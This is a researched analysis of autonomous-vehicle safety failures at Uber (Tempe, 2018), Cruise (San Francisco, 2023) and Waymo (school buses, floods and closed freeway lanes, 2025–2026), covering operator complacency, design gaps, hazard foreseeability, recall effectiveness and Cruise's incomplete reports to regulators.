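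Volvo's figure of 17 out of 20 may be too favourable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. However, the standard car's braking would very probably have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test at the crash speed with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

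### Why the operator was not watching

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and the final glance lasted from six seconds before impact until one second before. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

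The NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising an automated system watch it less closely than they should, usually because it so rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. It differs from the overtrust that led people to follow a robot through smoke, because people can become complacent without deciding to rely on the machine.

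Complacency makes it hard to estimate how much a human supervisor adds to safety. If a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator misses one mistake in 100, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. If engineers then reduce the software's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, an assessor who assumes the operator is as alert as before would expect one crash per million miles. But if the car's better performance has made the operator complacent enough to miss one mistake in ten, the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles.

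The operator started a television show before the drive began, so "complacency" may be too mild a word for her behavior. The NTSB calls one of her longer glances, of 26.5 seconds, a clear example of deliberate distraction. For a safety assessment, though, it matters little whether operators' attention drifts or they break the rules, as long as either is likely. Uber had evidence that operators were likely to break the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators violating the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They found these cases through infrequent checks of the camera footage, usually made only after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

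### How a clean record can mislead

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two, a pedestrian vandalised it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car, the latter after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The NTSB gives no comparison with ordinary cars on the same streets, so we can't tell from this list whether the test cars braked in ways that made rear-end collisions more likely. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that other people were the problem.

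By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had also travelled the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip covered the whole route. American drivers as a whole are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A system 50 times as deadly would still have had about a three in four chance of covering Uber's distance without killing anyone. The record was even weaker as evidence about the software, because two people had been on board to correct it for most of the programme.

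One death in that distance does not give a reliable rate either, especially when the route is of interest only because someone died there. Insurance Journal reported that some critics questioned the attention to a single death when vehicles killed almost 6,300 pedestrians in the United States in 2018. Their comparison is also unreliable, because it sets a national total against a small test fleet without accounting for miles driven.

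In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to misread such records. Engineers found damage to the shuttle's booster seals after several flights. The design allowed for none, but each time the shuttle returned safely, they found reasons to accept that amount of damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She stressed that the engineers followed their organisation's procedures and believed they were acting responsibly, so an outsider looking for a reckless decision would not have found one.

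Her account only partly fits Uber. NASA drifted from strict standards, and its formal reviews recorded each step, while Uber's group had no formal safety plan. The closest parallel is in how Uber enforced its rules for staff. The company required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but carried them out sporadically, and did not test this operator even after Herzberg's death. Operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, but supervisors rarely checked the footage to see whether they did.

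In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to a lucky escape. In one experiment, participants chose whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk than those without this information. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the choice felt less dangerous to them, because they did not judge the stated probability of failure to be any lower. When the odds are unknown, as they were in Tempe, a safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but the mileage calculation above suggests that it is weak evidence.

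In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, they found that the effect depends on how people see a near miss. People who saw one as a disaster that did not happen became more willing to take risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. The Uber operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks while the system was driving. If an operator took over in time, the company could have recorded the encounter as a safeguard that worked or as a person the software might have hit. The NTSB does not say how Uber interpreted such encounters, so the link to these experiments is a plausible guess.

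### Which failures somebody had foreseen

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Most accidents look that way afterwards, so the fairest evidence is what Uber knew or did before 18 March.

Uber foresaw and accepted several of the failures. It chose the one-second delay and the limit on braking, knowing that the car would sometimes fail to brake hard when a person was in front of it. It also knew that Volvo's emergency braking was off. Uber expected people to cross away from crosswalks, and used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for this. The software made no provision for such crossings because Uber had left that hazard to the operator.

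Other failures were foreseeable, but the report contains no evidence that Uber analysed them adequately. The NTSB concluded that Uber did not adequately recognise the risk of complacency, which researchers had already studied for decades. When Uber removed the second crew member, it considered the note-taking but apparently not the loss of a second person watching the road. The discarded positions are harder to classify. Uber's engineers must have known that a new label wiped an object's history, but the report does not establish whether they had worked out what would happen to someone whose label kept changing. They could have tested this on their own track with a person pushing a bicycle.

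Almost everything about the crash was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that Herzberg would cross at that place on that night, or the exact sequence of labels the car's software would give her. Her blood contained methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement, and her bicycle's wheels had no reflectors. But an assessor only had to imagine someone crossing a dark road at a bad moment. Landsberg notes that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70% away from intersections.

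Nearly every hazard involved in the Tempe crash was known, and Uber had a safeguard for each, but that safeguard was usually the operator. The crash is therefore poor evidence that autonomous systems cause harms no one could have imagined. Uber overlooked the risk of relying on the same safeguard for so many hazards, which meant that a single failure could remove several protections at once, as when one fire disabled five cooling systems at Browns Ferry. A systematic hazard analysis should catch this kind of dependence because it involves working out what happens when each safeguard fails.

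### Safety culture and commercial motives

The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing to the crash, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The head of operations also served as safety manager, although he had no experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber had a technical team for system safety. However, Uber had no separate division or manager responsible for safety in day-to-day testing. Arizona also required no application or safety review for tests with a person in the car.

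Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, came closer to judging Uber's motives when he said, as quoted in Insurance Journal, that the company "did not make safety the top priority". He did not say what the top priority was, and the NTSB's report contains no finding that Uber traded safety for money or speed. The nearest thing to evidence is Uber's own statement that using one operator per car let it increase the number of test vehicles. With the same staff, it could run up to twice as many cars and collect data faster, which would help any company competing to launch a driverless taxi.

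This gives reason to suspect commercial pressure, but there are other possible explanations. More test driving can also reveal more faults, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in these cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development. Landsberg suggested that Uber dropped the second person because testing was going so well, which would make overconfidence the main cause. Commercial pressure and overconfidence could easily have reinforced each other, since a company that wants to expand its fleet has little reason to question a good record.

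### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. When testing resumed in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with Volvo's warning and emergency braking left on. In those nine months, Uber had solved both problems that had led it to switch the Volvo equipment off. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority.

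The company also removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only lessen an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, though only at the new, lower speed. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber tested the new software itself, as Volvo had tested its own system, by simulating the crash. It found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

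Uber again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. It also set up a separate safety department under experienced managers. It planned to have a full safety management system in place by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its entire self-driving group to Aurora, another developer. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber regretted the crash and said it had made critical improvements.

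The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the problems. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) said the agency was still concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests. California alone had 62 developers with permits to test, but only 16 companies in the whole country had sent federal regulators the voluntary report on their safety measures.

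## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), started a ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 with no one behind the wheel, whereas Uber had relied on one employee in each test car to catch its software's mistakes. Cruise began charging for rides in June 2022. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its robotaxis ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath.

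Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators and the press. Cruise (2024) redacted parts of Exponent's report and filed both reports with a California regulator.

### From the green light to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. The light turned green and both set off. A woman then started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

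| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is about 21.5 feet from where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
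| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Even drivers who expect a hazard take at least 1.1 seconds to respond, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent's figures hardly support its other claim, that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. According to those figures, the robotaxi had more than two seconds after that collision to start braking and avoid her. It had tracked the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision,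 but it checked only whether either would get in its own way.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) is more critical of how the car drove before the impact. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down for people in crosswalks. The rule also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so the breach is less clear than he suggests. But he is right that speeding up towards a pedestrian leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens.

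### Why the car pulled over

The robotaxi's first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. Its software had rules for responding to a collision, based partly on what the car had hit and where. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact with the woman. But it registered a side impact, which the rules treated as less severe, so it tried to pull over to the edge of the road.

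Just before the impact, the woman was so low and so close to the car that its lidar, which locates objects with laser light, could barely detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software mistakenly placed her beside the car. The software had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not change what the car did next, because the rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

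The second error was in the robotaxi's map. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software did not classify the spot as an acceptable stopping place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

The car's software never detected that a woman was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped because her legs made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software classified as a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

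### A safety rule that caused harm

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Engineers say a vehicle that has stopped safely after a problem has reached a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name overstates how safe the stop is, because the industry's definition only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would be less risky. The definition also leaves out the risk to anyone who may be under the car.

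Cruise's cars had already blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and the city had objected. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to let the cars move out of the way by themselves after a crash, though he offers no documents to support this.

A simple calculation shows when the rule is safe. Let *h* be the expected harm from staying in the lane, *H* the harm from moving with someone trapped, and *p* the chance that someone is trapped. Moving is the better choice only if:

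p × H < h, or p < h / H

Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as the expected harm from blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. The chance may well be that low after a scrape between two cars. It was far higher in this case, because the car had just hit something it was programmed to treat as a possible person, seconds after it lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

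Waiting for advice would also have had little downside. Cruise had remote assistance staff, who could advise a driverless car but did not drive it. Staff in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within about five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving. In notes from a Cruise interview, one of them describes the woman on the car's bonnet and bumps that "you could see and hear", although Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview that person. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff.

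Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking had a similar flaw. Its purpose was to prevent violent braking at false alarms. Like Cruise's rule of moving the car after a collision, which was meant to prevent stranded cars, it became dangerous when the software misread its surroundings. Keeping the car still after every collision would not solve the problem, because the car could stop on a railway crossing. Designers have to ask what harm each safety behaviour could do if the car has misunderstood the situation that triggered it.

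### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

In Koopman's analysis, the design failed to deal with the hazard of the car moving with a pedestrian trapped under it. Quinn Emanuel's report includes comments by Cruise staff who thought it unreasonable to expect the software to anticipate such a crash. One called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering.

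An assessor needs only to imagine a person under the car, however they got there, and ask what the car will do. The staff had a point that few people would have listed a pedestrian who crosses one lane, stops in the next, and is thrown back into the first off another car's roof. But someone could also end up under a robotaxi after falling from a bicycle, tripping at a kerb or crawling after a ball.

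Cruise had plainly considered collisions with people, since its software ranked collisions by the likelihood of injury. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. It is hard to call the hazard of driving on after a collision unforeseeable when ordinary drivers are expected to guard against it. Both investigations show a gap in the design, but they excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so they do not establish whether anyone at Cruise had noticed it.

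Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car operated as designed but on incorrect information about the scene, a kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would have had to explain how the car checked that nobody was underneath it before it moved.

Cruise later estimated that, with the old software, such a collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fox Business, *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*). The company said it had driven more than five million miles before this crash without injuring a pedestrian. If its estimate was right, a fleet had a 60% to 95% chance of covering five million miles without a collision of this kind, so the clean record was little evidence that the hazard was absent. Cruise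 made the estimate after the crash and had an interest in a low number, but even by this estimate, a larger fleet driving 100 million miles a year could expect between one and ten such collisions annually.

### What Cruise told the press and regulators

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its executives tried to correct the coverage. One wrote that the company was "under siege". In the early hours of 3 October, the communications team drafted a talking point for reporters saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. This was false, but Quinn Emanuel accepts that the team did not yet know that.

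At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director messaged colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators later that morning. It appears in the notes from one preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". Yet well into the afternoon, Cruise kept giving journalists the inaccurate account and a video that left out the dragging.

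Cruise met with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permit. It planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The engineering director played it over a poor internet connection, so officials probably didn't see all of it. They asked nothing about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. At a fourth meeting, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, the video played properly and officials asked about the dragging.

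Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not get a copy until ten days later. Two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. It reasoned that a company hiding the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to have sent the video to another on the same day. It also reported evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, but did not think this proved a plan to deceive.

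### The limits of a review that the company paid for

Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Some witnesses were unavailable after Cruise cut its staff by 24%. Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied. Koopman recommends assuming that both firms presented the most favourable picture they could.

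In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's. He also thinks the report was too gentle about what Cruise told the press. In his view, Cruise was at some point misleading the public intentionally, because it knew its statement was wrong and chose not to correct it.

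The review still published embarrassing messages and accused senior executives of failing in their duties. Many of those executives had already left, so criticising them also helped the new management present the problem as past. The finding on intent deserves more suspicion because it could affect whether the company faced charges.

NHTSA later found Cruise's crash reports incomplete and, under a consent order, required the company to pay $1.5 million and accept closer oversight. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if it kept to the terms.

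This does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel, because the charge concerned a written report, while Cruise described the law firm's finding on intent as applying to the spoken briefings of 3 October. But Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omissions in the written reports to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the work to a paralegal. Koopman notes that, according to messages in the law firm's report, Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had approved an account that left out the dragging. Cruise made its admission as part of a settlement, and no court tested it at trial, but it makes confusion alone a much less convincing explanation.

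### Whether neglecting safety paid

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. Two days later, the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide. In November it issued a software recall, formally notifying NHTSA of a safety defect that it would fix with an update. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) reports the defect in all 950 systems it covers. Before the suspension, the chief executive had defended keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an extremely rare "edge case". He left after the suspension, along with the chief product officer, the head of communications and nine others.

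In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and that it expected the restructuring to cut spending by more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, against revenue of less than $500 million.

Cruise is only a possible counterexample to the claim that neglecting safety is profitable, because nobody can say whether GM would have persisted without the crash. GM did not cite the crash as a reason for stopping. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and a business losing that much might have closed anyway. The crash probably made matters worse by keeping Cruise off the road while its rival Waymo grew.

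The two federal penalties came to $2 million, less than one day of the spending that GM expected to save. Losing the permit was much more serious, and Koopman argues that Cruise lost it mainly because of how it handled the regulators. On that reading, the company was punished far more for failing to disclose the dragging than for building a car that could drag someone. A competitor with the same gap in its software but no such accident would have faced no penalty, and by Cruise's own estimate most small fleets would have avoided such an accident. The outcome gives companies a strong reason to report a crash fully and a weaker one to look for the hazard beforehand, especially when limited liability caps what their owners can lose. NHTSA's order partly addressed this by requiring Cruise to report how it assessed the safety of its operations, but the order came only after the woman had been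 hurt.

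## Waymo, school buses and floodwater, 2025–2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with stopped school buses and flooded roads in 2025 and 2026, and the trouble continued after it had announced repairs. Both hazards were foreseeable, whereas Cruise's staff could argue that few people would have imagined their crash. Independent analyses cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, but an overall average can hide poor performance on a particular hazard.

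### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. The rule protects children who may be crossing where drivers cannot see them. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right side of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing the stop arm and coming near students who were getting off.

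A local television station broadcast a video of this, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on that one report. Since Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Atlanta's schools had reported six incidents since May in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by late November, or about 1.5 for each week of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, whereas in Atlanta someone had to witness the violation. A city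 without bus cameras could therefore have had as many violations as Austin without anyone knowing.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo declined. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes the district's police chief, who told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Koopman points to less disruptive options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. As far as he knows, Waymo did neither.

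### A courtesy that misfired

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features for getting out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. These features had not caused this behaviour until Waymo combined them with the new predictions.

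| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | The software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First pass that Waymo later traces to it |
| October | Engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an update outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

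By the time Waymo filed the recall, every car had the update, so the filing only put the defect and its remedy on record.

Getting out of a bus's way is sensible but, like Cruise's rule of pulling over after a collision, it became dangerous when the car misread the scene. Engineers who reviewed only that feature, or only the new predictions, might have found nothing wrong. Replaying encounters with stopped school buses on the new software would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, given how often it appeared on the road. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed.

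The August release may not have been the only cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of passes, which suggests that some had occurred earlier. The Atlanta count goes back to May, although the newspaper does not date each incident. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin alone. Some of the other incidents may not have led to citations, but some may have had another cause that the November update did not address.

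Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour had led to no collisions, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians had kept working as the cars drove past the buses. A car that breaks the rule may indeed still brake for a child, but the number of passes is too small to show how reliable that protection is. The Austin and Atlanta schools reported 25 passes. Even if each pass had a one in ten chance of hitting a child, which is higher than anyone suggests, there would be about a 7% chance of no collisions.

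Even with working sensors, an autonomous vehicle cannot always avoid hitting someone who runs out from behind a large vehicle. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) does not mention a school bus in its account.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, the road was dry, and the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events from video evidence.

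The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed in the next lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

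The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help. When a car is already stationary, the main thing a remote agent can do is let it proceed, so a wrong answer can turn a safe stop into a violation. An assessor might miss this risk by assuming that remote assistance can only add protection.

The cost of such mistakes depends on how often a car asks when the bus really does have its signals on. Call that share *b*, and the chance that an agent then wrongly answers "No" *r*. If the car always obeys:

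illegal passes per question = b × r

Suppose that cars send agents 1,000 queries about school buses, that 95% of the buses have active signals, and that agents are wrong 1% of the time. The agents' answers would lead to about ten illegal passes and spare the cars at most 50 needless waits. If the cars always waited for the bus to leave or switch off its lights, they would make no illegal passes of this kind. That rule would need an exception, because a car could otherwise wait all day behind a parked yellow bus, but Waymo could require stronger evidence for going than for staying. Adding a second agent would help only if that person did not repeat the first agent's mistake, and a repeat is more likely when both look at the same poor picture.

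The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and doubt about either could have led to that answer. The agent may also have seen other traffic passing and assumed that the bus was not loading.

In the Cruise case, Koopman argued that the car should have waited for permission from remote staff before moving. The Waymo did wait, but a remote agent wrongly gave it permission. November's software update could hardly have prevented this, since it made the car stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the agent had just told the car there wasn't one.

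Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, and four of them passed it before the Waymo did. This does not give a rate for human drivers, because the NTSB does not count those who stopped. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped buses each group had met as well as how many it had passed.

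### Whether the repair worked

Austin's cameras allowed a quick check of the November update. If violations occurred independently at 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without one would be about 5% (e⁻³), so such a gap would have been fairly good evidence of some improvement. But the district had recorded a 20th violation by 1 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025).

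Two weeks without a violation would not have shown that the problem was over. Suppose the August software caused four in five violations and the update stopped all of those. Austin would still have about 0.3 violations a week, or one every three weeks. A company that watched for two weeks would then have a 55% chance of seeing none and concluding that the repair was complete.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has fixed the defect. It did so because most of the incidents found in its earlier inquiry had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

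The cars may have passed buses less often after the repair, even though most of the incidents happened then. The August software had been on most of the fleet for only about two months when the update was complete, while the inquiry covered a much longer period afterward, and more people were looking for incidents. But the number after the repair was probably not small. At least 20 of the incidents that the Austin and Atlanta schools reported seem to have happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted them all, there must have been more than 20 later incidents, because they were the majority.

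Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is strong evidence of progress in Austin. The period includes about 20 school weeks, even excluding the summer holiday, and at the old rate the chance of no violations would be practically zero. However, a pass leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and someone acts on the record. The first pass that Waymo traced to the August software brought no citation. The improvement may also come from changes Waymo made after November 2025. In that case, its cars could now be performing well and NHTSA would still be right to doubt the recall remedy.

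### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Crews had pulled another empty Waymo from high water in the city on 4 April.

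Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not cross. The recall for this defect, filed in May, covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites a company safety comparison based on 170 million driverless miles. Even that many miles can include very few floods, especially when much of the driving is in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The record became less relevant to flooding as Waymo moved into cities with heavier rain.

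Water depth is also hard to judge. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV that cars do not usually carry equipment to measure how deep a puddle is, and that people struggle to judge this too (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026). But a car can stop without knowing the depth. In San Antonio, the car had detected the danger, but its response was too weak.

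While it developed a final remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places where floods were likely. This interim remedy did not change how the cars responded to floodwater, so it worked only if a warning came before the flooding. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued an alert, and an empty Waymo stopped in deep water, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Another Waymo drove a journalist through one pool of water and into a second, leaving her stranded.

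Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports. It had earlier believed it could fix the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

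Flooding disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November 2026, when several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams. The company paused service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped its Bay Area service before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early protects reliably when the forecast is accurate, but it doesn't test how well the cars can assess water on their own.

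### Closed freeway lanes

A third repair failed in a similar way. In April and May 2026, Waymos in Arizona and California drove into freeway construction zones and ignored closed ramps. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo said none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

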